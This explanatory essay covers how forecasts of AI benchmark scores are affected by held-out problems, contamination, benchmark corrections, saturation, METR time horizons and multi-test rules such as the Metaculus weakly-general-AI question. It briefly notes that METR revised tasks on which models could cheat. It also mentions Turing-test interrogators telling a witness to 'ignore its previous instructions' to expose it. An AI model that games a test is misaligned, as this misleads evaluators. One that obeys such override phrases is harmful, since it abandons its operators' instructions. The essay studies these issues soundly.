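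Epoch AI later published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned all 300 problems it had commissioned and had most of the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising the 50 held-out problems, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

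Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not prevent it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically. The AI Digest survey opened on 30 November, so for nearly three weeks its respondents made FrontierMath forecasts without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test.

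OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. One of its researchers said publicly that the company had not used them to guide o3's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the reported score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-out problems. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to keep its promise, because a company that trains on its hardest test can no longer use it to measure progress.

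Critics pointed out that outsiders could not check a verbal promise, and they also worried about uses other than training. A developer with the answers can score 20 experimental versions of a model and continue with the best one, as developers did with private variants on Arena. Even though none of the versions has trained on the test, this selection favours versions that suit those particular problems. OpenAI's researcher denied this as well, but the agreement, as Epoch AI described it, covered only training.

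In Epoch AI's own test, o3 scored at most 18.7%, lower than in OpenAI's test, but the difference doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and OpenAI's test covered an earlier set of 180 problems. Comparing the score on the held-out problems with the score on the rest is a more direct check, because both can come from a single run.

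### What 50 held-out problems can show

Suppose a model truly solves 40% of problems like these, and the evaluator compares its score on 50 held-out problems with its score on 250 others. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{250}} \approx 0.076$$

or 7.6 points, so a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be chance. If access to the solutions raised the score on the 250 problems by 10 points, this comparison would give a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. Holding out half of the 300 problems would raise that to about 42%. To detect a 10-point effect four times out of five, the evaluator would need about 375 problems in each group, more than FrontierMath has altogether.

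Comparing a model's scores on held-out problems with its scores on the rest can settle little. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI has, and 42% of the 53 held-out ones. Epoch AI notes that the difference is not statistically significant. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 25 points, so the data are consistent with no effect or a very large one. A forecasting question on whether any model would reach 45% would resolve Yes on the overall score of 50%, but No if only the held-out problems counted.

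On Tier 4 the gap goes the other way, with GPT-5.4 Pro solving 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI can see and 11 of the 20 it can't. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 5 and 10, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there is "no evidence of over-fitting". This is true, but the scores are only weak evidence against over-fitting. If the two groups were equally difficult and access made no difference, a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur only about 3% of the time. The 20 held-out problems are probably easier, in which case a model could benefit from OpenAI's access to the other 28 solutions and still do worse on those 28.

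An evaluator could correct for this by testing models from companies that have seen neither group's solutions. If Google's and Anthropic's models also do 30 points better on the held-out problems, the gap comes from the problems themselves. An OpenAI model with a much smaller gap would be suspicious. But with only 20 problems in one group, the effect would have to be enormous to be detectable.

Traders tried to forecast the result of such a check for o3. Manifold's *Will o3 perform as well on the FrontierMath holdout dataset* would resolve Yes if the model scored between 20% and 30% on the held-out problems. On 50 problems, a model with a true rate of 25% would score in that range about 67% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 15% would do so about 21% of the time. A Yes would therefore be only about three times as likely if o3's reported 25% was accurate as it would be if the true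 rate was 15%. The market would also resolve No if OpenAI refused the test or if Epoch AI had not finished it by the end of 2024, a date that traders assumed was a mistake for 2025.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in a test. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro because anyone can read those tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, and the benchmark had been in use for a year and a half before a revision addressed errors in 42% of its problems. A forecaster who relies on a private test can worry less about contamination, but has to trust that the evaluator's answers are right.

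A secret problem may also have a published solution, or most of one. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding it was useful research, but probably not what the author meant to test.

### Questions written after the training data ends

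An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by writing new questions, testing models on them and then publishing everything. The questions need to stay secret only until the test, and outsiders can check them afterwards. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models did much worse on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, if the problems had appeared after the models' training data ended. On older problems, the models' success was closely related to how often a problem appeared on GitHub.

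LiveBench takes its questions from recent competitions, scientific abstracts, news articles and datasets. Its organisers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test is renewed roughly every six months. They wait a month before publishing new questions, which keeps a sixth of the test private at any time. A model with very recent training data could still have seen the rest.

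New questions stop a model from reciting answers, but a developer can still train it on the format. One LiveBench task asks models to correct typing errors that a program inserted into new abstracts. Anyone can generate thousands of similar exercises from old abstracts, and a model trained on them would improve at this task without necessarily becoming a better editor.

The main difficulty for a forecaster is that the test changes. White and colleagues replace LiveBench's oldest and easiest tasks first, and loosely aim for the best models to solve 30% to 70% of the questions. Suppose a model scores 60% overall and 90% on the easiest sixth of the test. If the organisers replace that sixth with harder questions and the model solves 50% of them, its overall score falls to 53.3%, even though the model hasn't changed. The range of subjects has changed too. LiveBench had 18 tasks in six categories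 in 2024, while *Position* (2026) collected results from 21 datasets in seven categories.

A question such as "will any model score 80% on LiveBench by the end of next year?" is therefore partly about how hard the organisers will make the test. Rolling tests are better suited to questions about who leads on a given day, like Kalshi's coding contract, because all the models face the same questions. Even then, it matters who writes the questions. Abacus.AI sponsored LiveBench, employed several of its authors and has models on the leaderboard. There is no sign that it has misused its position, but the monthly delay doesn't keep new questions from people inside the company.

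Competition papers are new for everyone, but they tend to be short. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, ten unpublished problems from their own research, and gave AI developers a week to solve them. OpenAI solved five, according to *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026). In another test of ten research problems, covered by Scientific American, the best entry solved "six or seven". With ten problems, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the difference between those results would not show progress even if both sets were equally difficult. The best entry also combined an OpenAI model with a "council" that included Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so a question about which company's model came first would have had no clear answer.

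### Problems nobody has solved

A model can't have memorised an answer that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems lists problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a computer can check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a program can check one just by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows.

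Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that each problem has its own checking program, or verifier, and that Epoch AI sells access to them. By September 2026 only OpenAI had bought access. A company with a verifier can make as many attempts as it likes and announce only the one that works. This is the pass@k problem again, but it matters less here than on an ordinary test, because a correct Hadamard matrix solves the problem even if it took a million attempts to find. The company would still have an advantage in a race with others, and it could find an answer that exploits a fault in the verifier.

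Many forecasts about this list would be hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems, or 5 to 20 of the 50 listed in July 2026, have no solution that a verifier could accept. A forecast that AI will solve 90% of the list could therefore be impossible for any system to meet. Epoch AI also doesn't publish percentage scores for the models, and it retires problems once somebody solves them.

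The list can also change after a forecast has come true. In March 2026, Epoch AI announced in *First AI solution on FrontierMath* that AI had settled a conjecture about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). A forecast that AI would solve a problem from the list by the summer would have resolved Yes. At the end of July, Epoch AI removed the problem because it had decided the problem was never notable enough to include.

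Deciding whether AI solved a problem can be harder than checking the solution. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI credited humans on August 11, 2026, with solving a famous algebra problem about a structure called M23. For AI to get credit, the core ideas had to come unambiguously from it, and one of the solvers had said it was practically impossible to separate the human and machine contributions. The next day, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which an Anthropic researcher had attributed to three people and Claude.

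Both rulings relied heavily on how the solvers described their own work, and an AI company's employees have an interest in crediting its model. In September Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people probably would not have solved without AI. It relabelled several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. The new label could therefore have changed the answer for a forecaster who had written "AI will solve M23" in the spring. The question needed to specify whether people could state the problem, offer general encouragement, or choose between promising approaches.

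A fixed procedure can remove most of this ambiguity. In August 2026 Epoch AI set up a second list, of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. A model can either prove or disprove each one, so a false conjecture doesn't make an item impossible. It must write its answer in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model works alone, with one attempt, $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet connection. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two conjectures, in the first tests. One of the problems counts as three conjectures, so a single breakthrough could add more than Astra's whole score.

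Meanwhile, other people were working on the same conjectures without those limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, counting those from anyone, with or without AI. Many came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The accuracy of a forecast of how many would be solved by the end of October therefore depended heavily on when OpenAI chose to publish, and a trend fitted to September's results would have been little help.

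The release also shows why a forecast needs to define "solved". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model tried, or 9%. Only 63% of the results settle the whole problem, so the rate of full solutions is about 6%. Another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI published its prompts for ten of the results, so a resolver could not tell how much guidance people had given the model on the rest.

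Once solutions are public, later models may train on them. Epoch AI addresses this by leaving out any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also changes old scores. Astra's score, for example, would fall from 3% to zero because the two conjectures it solved would be excluded.

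## What happens when a benchmark is corrected, replaced or saturated?

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath after finding faults in 147 of the 350 original problems (42%). It corrected 135 and removed the other 12. By then, people had been forecasting FrontierMath scores for a year and a half, and some of their forecasts had already resolved.

### How the errors came to light

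When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had an ambiguous statement, a wrong stored answer or a broken checking script. Such errors are hard to notice on a test that almost nobody can pass, because a correct answer marked wrong looks like any other failure. More of the errors became visible as models improved. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of a public problem and noticed that several models had correctly answered the problem as worded.

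OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screen the benchmark for suspect problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. By 11 May, the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though the human checks were unfinished, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final count is in the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

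| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Using models to screen a benchmark for errors probably catches some errors more easily than others. If problems are flagged when models disagree with the stored answer, a wrong stored answer that the models also give will go unnoticed. Corrections found this way would therefore raise scores more often than lower them.

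Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that models ranked in a similar order on version 2 but all scored higher. Claude Fable 5 led version 2 with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had set records of 50% and 38% on version 1.

Those are different models, so the gap between their scores reflects both progress in AI and corrections to the benchmark. GPT-5.5 is a better guide because it has a score on both versions of Tier 4. Digital Applied (2026), a guide for businesses that buy AI products, reports about 35% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one. That is a second-hand source, though The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives a similar figure for the new version, about 75%.

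The repairs can just about explain the doubling of GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, perhaps with some luck in the second run. Epoch AI scores models on the unpublished problems, of which Tier 4 had 48 before the correction and has 41 now, so GPT-5.5 went from solving about 17 problems to about 30. Only 12 problems in Tier 4 were corrected. If the model solved all 12, as well as the 17 it had solved before, it would reach 29.

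### Should a settled forecast be reopened?

The 2025 AI Digest survey settled its FrontierMath question on version 1, at 40.7%, within a point of the median forecast. But 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty. Suppose the leading model had failed all of those, and would have done as well on the corrected problems as it did on the sound ones. Its score on a corrected test would have been

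$$\frac{0.407}{1 - 128/300} \approx 0.71$$

The median forecast would then have been 31 points too low. The model may well have passed some of the faulty problems, in which case the correction would have added less. Still, the survey's near-perfect result on mathematics could be partly due to two errors cancelling out.

The correction also casts doubt on what people learned from the result. Epoch AI's analyst had predicted in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and had thought even 75% reasonable. When the top score was only 40.7%, he attributed his error to trusting the benchmark's difficulty tiers and reading too much into o3. His forecast may have been more accurate about the models' abilities than he realised.

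There is a good case for leaving such results alone. The respondents forecast a score on the test as it stood, and anyone worried about faulty problems could have lowered their forecast. The correction came more than five months after the deadline, when a prediction market would already have paid out. If a later audit could reverse a payout, only the people who lost would have a reason to look for errors. The models may also be unavailable for a retest. When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon tasks, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

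One argument for reopening a resolved question is that a wrong answer key is a marking error, and a teacher who finds one regrades the exam. Forecasters' track records also affect how much people trust their next forecasts, so an uncorrected error can go on misleading people. Suppose a forecaster had put an 80% chance on a score of at least 50% by the end of 2025. With a reported score of 40.7%, her Brier score is 0.64. If the corrected score would have been above 50%, her Brier score should have been 0.04.

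The work needed to correct benchmark scores depends on what was wrong. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded its stored answers, and five model configurations gained a point. The other had an error in the problem statement, so the stored answers didn't show how models would have handled the correct version. Epoch AI had to run the models again, but only reran those that had scored over 10%.

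Regrading stored answers involves few new decisions, so a platform could reasonably allow it for a few weeks after a deadline. A rerun requires somebody to choose the models and settings after everyone knows who stands to gain. For version 2, a sensible compromise is to leave payouts as they are and recalculate track records where somebody has rerun the old models, since Brier scores are easy to recompute and nobody has to give money back.

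### Why the last few points tell so little

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, the leading models scored under 2%. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians Epoch AI consulted, thought AI might take several years to solve the hardest problems. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025 and wrote that AI might not solve some of the Tier 4 problems for decades.

| System | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
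|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | 1 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 2 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2 | 97.6% |

In September 2026 Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. 量子位 explains that this meant AI had solved every problem at least once, counting all models and all attempts. Astra had just solved the last remaining problem. That problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also uses the word "saturates", but for a single model's score of 98%. No model in the table has scored 100%, so a forecast that AI would "solve Tier 4" by September could have resolved as true or false, depending on whether one model had to solve every problem.

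Near the top of a scale, a large improvement in a model barely changes its score. Suppose a model gets a typical problem right with probability $p$, and an improvement doubles its odds of success, $p/(1-p)$. A model that starts at 50% rises to 67%, which is about seven of the 41 problems. A model that starts at 95% rises to 97.4%, which is one problem. More generally, if $\theta$ is the logarithm of the odds, then

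$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$$

The slope is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.05 at 95%, so the same improvement raises the score about one-fifth as much at 95%.

Chance also matters more here. To score at least 95% on 41 problems, a model can fail no more than two. A model that fails 7% of such problems in the long run will reach that score about 45% of the time, and one that fails 3% will reach it about 88% of the time. The second model makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but a forecast with a 95% threshold could easily resolve the same way for both.

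The same applies to a 90% threshold, which on 41 problems means solving 37. Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5 at 88%, or 36 problems, while 量子位 lists it at 90.2%, or 37. The outcome of a forecast that some model would pass 90% by the end of June could have depended on that one-problem difference.

High thresholds can also be impossible to reach. The problems that good models still fail are disproportionately broken, as they were on SWE-bench Verified. In an extreme example from METR, faulty tasks cap every model's score at 98%, so the length of task that models can complete with 99% reliability is measured as zero, however good the models are.

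On the old Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score was 62%, so a forecast of 90% could not have come true. On the day Epoch AI released the corrected version, Fable 5 was one problem short of 90%, though the models had not changed.

### A market that outgrew its answers

A forecasting question can also stop distinguishing between likely outcomes long before models reach the top of the benchmark. Manifold's first market on the best FrontierMath score of 2025 offered narrow ranges at the low end, such as 5–10% and 10–20%, but a single range for everything from 30% to 100%. That top range seemed generous when the record was 2%. Within weeks, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, and the top answer became nearly certain, with a price of 89% in one snapshot.

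The traders were right, but the price was no longer very informative, because a trader who expected 35% and one who expected 95% would both have bought the same answer. One trader suggested new ranges, and Manifold opened a second market with finer ones. It promised to do the same wherever AI exceeded expectations. Manifold could have avoided the problem by starting with 20 ranges, but it thought that would have spread the market's liquidity too thinly.

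Opening a second market is an easy fix because it leaves the first one unchanged. But the two aren't equally hard, and comparisons between them have to account for that. Correctly predicting "30–100%" after o3 took much less skill than picking the right ten-point range.

### Changing the ruler

METR's time horizon has no highest score, so it ought to be less prone to saturation. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of its tasks, has a model attempt them several times, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of success is

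$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A model's 50% horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its suite, which had 170 tasks, with version 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. It published 50% horizons on both versions for these seven models.

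| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the improved suite, estimates fell for the weakest models and rose for the strongest, so progress over the same period now looks faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which changes what the suite measures, but it considers the improvement worth that change.

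When exam boards replace a paper, they can have some candidates sit both versions and use the results to convert marks. This is called linking. For time horizons, the simplest link is a straight line between the logarithms:

$$\log_2 H_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta' \log_2 H_{\text{old}}$$

If $\beta'$ is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the growth rate stays the same. If $\beta'$ is greater than 1, the new version multiplies longer horizons by a larger factor, so the growth rate rises.

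With Costa's slope of 1.206, four doublings on the old scale become about 4.8 on the new one. The 95% interval runs from 4.1 to 5.6 doublings, so a 16-fold rise on the old scale could be anywhere from a 17-fold to a 47-fold rise on the new one. A line through the seven rounded pairs in METR's January table has a slope of about 1.26, which is consistent with the drop in doubling time. A modelling mistake that METR corrected in March may explain part of the difference between the two slopes.

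Seven systems are enough to detect a stretch of about 25% four times out of five. Costa estimates that METR would need 31 systems tested on both versions to detect a 10% stretch equally reliably. The uncertainty in a slope shrinks with the square root of the number of systems, so making it 2.5 times smaller would take about six times as many, or 44. The estimate is lower than that because a sample as small as seven also carries a large statistical penalty. The corresponding number for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro is 23.

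The slope in the MMLU comparison, which is based on six systems, also depends on the scale used. It is 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in logarithms. Anyone converting old scores into new ones has to choose a scale first, and that choice can determine whether there appears to be any stretch at all.

Costa's paper is a preprint by one author, and these samples are small. Leaving out one system at a time gives METR slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes. Such random error tends to make an estimated slope too low, so the true stretch could be larger. The exact figure shouldn't be relied on heavily, but METR's own doubling times also suggest a stretch.

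### METR's measure near its limit

A time horizon has no upper limit, but METR can't measure one much longer than its longest tasks. Version 1.1 has no task over 30 hours, and in February 2026 METR described even this enlarged suite as nearly saturated. It then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. In May METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

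METR's time-horizon measure has in practice reached its limit for the strongest models, at least until METR adds longer tasks. A forecast that some model would reach a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 would be hard to settle on the existing suite, because Mythos Preview's interval includes both 10 and 24 hours.

Near a benchmark's limit, the result depends increasingly on statistical choices. In March METR examined its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and when METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's record. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. A forecasting question with a 10-hour threshold would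 resolve Yes or No depending on choices that METR considers reasonable either way.

METR also found that noise in its estimates of how long tasks take people probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. It suspects that many of its longest tasks are shorter than their labels, since the most extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated. One correction for this lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

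Forecasters would find it hard to switch to another measure. Costa's audit of the public evidence on AI progress collected 71 quantitative results, 52 of them from METR's time-horizon work. None of the 35 open-weight models in the audit had a METR horizon. The audit is a selected sample of the evidence, but if METR changes its tasks again, much of the data behind current forecasts will change at once.

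### What a question writer can do in advance

A question writer who expects a benchmark to change has several options, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Clause | What happens when the benchmark changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Version lock | Only scores on the named version count | No despite the capability, because faults cap the score or nobody runs the old version |
| Named successor | The updated version counts | Yes or No because the scale moved |
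| Conversion rule | A formula turns new scores into old ones | A wrong verdict near the threshold, because the formula is imprecise |
| Open-ended answer | Forecasters give a number or a date | Little difference between good and bad forecasts once scores bunch at the top |
| Annulment | Nobody gets a score | Lost forecasts, possibly the most informative ones |

Locking a forecast question to one version of a benchmark works best over a short period. METR's list of version 1.0 horizons ends with models from November 2025, so a question locked to that version would have covered no new models in 2026. Some benchmarks, such as OSWorld, have no stable version to lock. Epoch AI notes that a major update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and that about a tenth of its tasks rely on live data from the web.

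The 2026 Tier 4 question has a successor clause that covers updated versions "with comparable difficulty". Before the correction, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more at 4%, which was reasonable, even generous, for a test on which 38% of the problems were faulty. The corrected problems were about as hard as before for a mathematician, but a model was far more likely to get credit for solving them. The clause doesn't distinguish between the difficulty of solving the problems and the difficulty of getting credit for them. Anyone who knew in the spring that a correction was coming had a large advantage.

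A successor with a similar name can be much harder. If a clause accepted any successor, FrontierMath Erdős might have counted, and Astra's score would have dropped from 98% to 3%, the score Epoch AI measured on that benchmark, without Astra getting any worse. FrontierMath Erdős may also need corrections. AI translated 18 of its 68 conjectures into Lean, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

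It would be safer to accept a successor only if the evaluator has run several of the same models on both versions and each model's two scores are close. If the scores differ, a conversion rule can help, provided the writer fixes the scale and the minimum number of shared models beforehand. With a link as uncertain as METR's, the rule should also cover converted scores that are too close to the threshold to call.

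Asking forecasters to predict the score itself avoids the trouble with Manifold's 30–100% range. It also lets people apply their own thresholds afterwards, and a small correction to the score changes a forecaster's error only slightly, whereas it could turn a Yes into a No. This helps less when a benchmark is nearly saturated. If the best score is certain to fall between 95% and 100%, a careless forecaster who says 97% will do about as well as a careful one. Asking when a model will first pass a threshold makes it easier to tell the two forecasters apart, but the answer still depends on which version of the benchmark counts on that date.

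Annulling a question is the natural choice when nothing is left to measure. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from "medium" to "high", and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the question resolved N/A and nobody was scored on it.

Annulling the question was fair to the respondents, who could not forecast a rating that no longer existed. But OpenAI controlled both what the rating was and whether to publish one. If a company is more likely to drop a category when a higher rating would be awkward, annulment removes the cases in which forecasters who expected a rise were right. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped the category for this reason. The survey could instead have used the last published rating, which would have resolved the question as No and given the median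 forecaster a Brier score of 0.16. Every forecaster would then have received a score, but some might have been marked wrong about a capability that OpenAI had stopped rating.

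## Is it safer to require several benchmarks?

Someone who doesn't trust any single benchmark can require several. A system might have to pass all of them, or only a minimum number. Alternatively, an organisation can merge many scores into one index, and forecasters can set a value for the index to reach.

Take four tests. Each one passes a system that has the target capability 90% of the time, and a system that lacks it 20% of the time. Suppose for now that the results are independent, so luck on one test has no bearing on luck on the next. If a system passes each of $n$ tests with probability $p$, the chance that it passes at least $k$ of them is

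$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The table uses $p = 0.9$ for a capable system and $p = 0.2$ for an incapable one. Its last two columns assume a 30% chance that the capability has arrived, as in the example at the start.

| Rule | Capable system passes | Incapable system passes | Chance of capability after a Yes | Chance of capability after a No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
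| All four | 65.6% | 0.16% | 99% | 13% |
| Three of four | 94.8% | 2.7% | 94% | 2% |
| Two of four | 99.6% | 18.1% | 70% | 0.2% |

Requiring all four almost rules out a false pass, so a Yes is strong evidence that the system is capable. But this rule misses a capable system about a third of the time, and a No is less informative than a No from a single test. Requiring three of four does better than a single test in every column, because a capable system can fail one benchmark by accident and still pass overall.

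It also matters whether the same system has to pass every test. Suppose ten incapable systems each take the four tests. The chance that at least one system passes all four is about 1.6%. If different systems may pass different tests, the chance that each test is passed by at least one system is about 63%.

The low false-pass rates depend heavily on the tests being independent. If an incapable system passes a test only when the answers were in its training data, and the answers to all four tests either leaked together or didn't leak at all, then it passes all four or none. Requiring four tests is then no safer than requiring one, and the false-pass rate is back at 20%.

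A partly shared cause of false passes is nearly as harmful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the answers to all four tests leaked, in which case an incapable system passes them all. Otherwise, it passes each test independently about 11% of the time. Each test alone still has a false-pass rate of 20%, but the rate for all four together is 10%, about 60 times the figure in the table. Adding more tests with the same weakness cannot bring the combined rate below 10%. A question writer therefore gains more from tests that fail for different reasons than from more tests.

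### The first "weakly general" AI

Metaculus has run the best-known question of this kind since January 2020, when a user named Anthony opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tests that a typical college-educated person should find easy.

| Test | What the system must do |
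|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Winograd-type test | Score at least 90% on a robust version, such as Winogrande |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students (600 points in 2016) from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play |

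The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges chatted by text with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. In a Winograd test, a system reads sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and has to work out what is too big. The SAT is an American university entrance exam.

All four passes must come from one "unified" system, not four specialist programs in one package. Metaculus says such a system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees while playing the game.

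In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick posted a tally of the four tests, which Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the game. But these are three different models, and GPT-3 could read only text, so it could not have taken the SAT from page images. A newer model can probably do whatever its predecessors could, but to resolve the question, someone would have to show that one system can pass all four tests, or its developers would have to say so credibly.

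### The Turing test

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called this the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. It now has the best published evidence of a pass. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the human, so 50% means that interrogators did no better than guessing.

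| System | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They then measured win rates in new games, so luck in the exploratory study would not have inflated those rates. Still, GPT-4.5 passed only with the right instructions, and the Metaculus text doesn't specify whether a system may have special instructions for each test.

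Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, over a person nearly a quarter of the time, so they cannot have been very demanding. But random guessing doesn't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because it would pull the rate towards 50%. A better objection is that the interrogators asked the wrong things. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The few who said something strange, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, identified the human most reliably.

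This matters for the forecast because Metaculus administrators have interpreted the Loebner clause as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models, which is some evidence that better-informed judges would not have done much better. But knowing about chatbots is different from having practice at unmasking them, and the median game had only eight messages. The study is good evidence that GPT-4.5 meets the clause as an ordinary reader would understand it, but weaker evidence that it meets the clause as the administrators interpret it.

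A capable system can also fail a Turing test for reasons unrelated to ability. It may know too much, or refuse a request that a person would laugh at. In Jones and Bergen's study, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who noticed that a witness didn't know something any AI would know.

### The SAT clause

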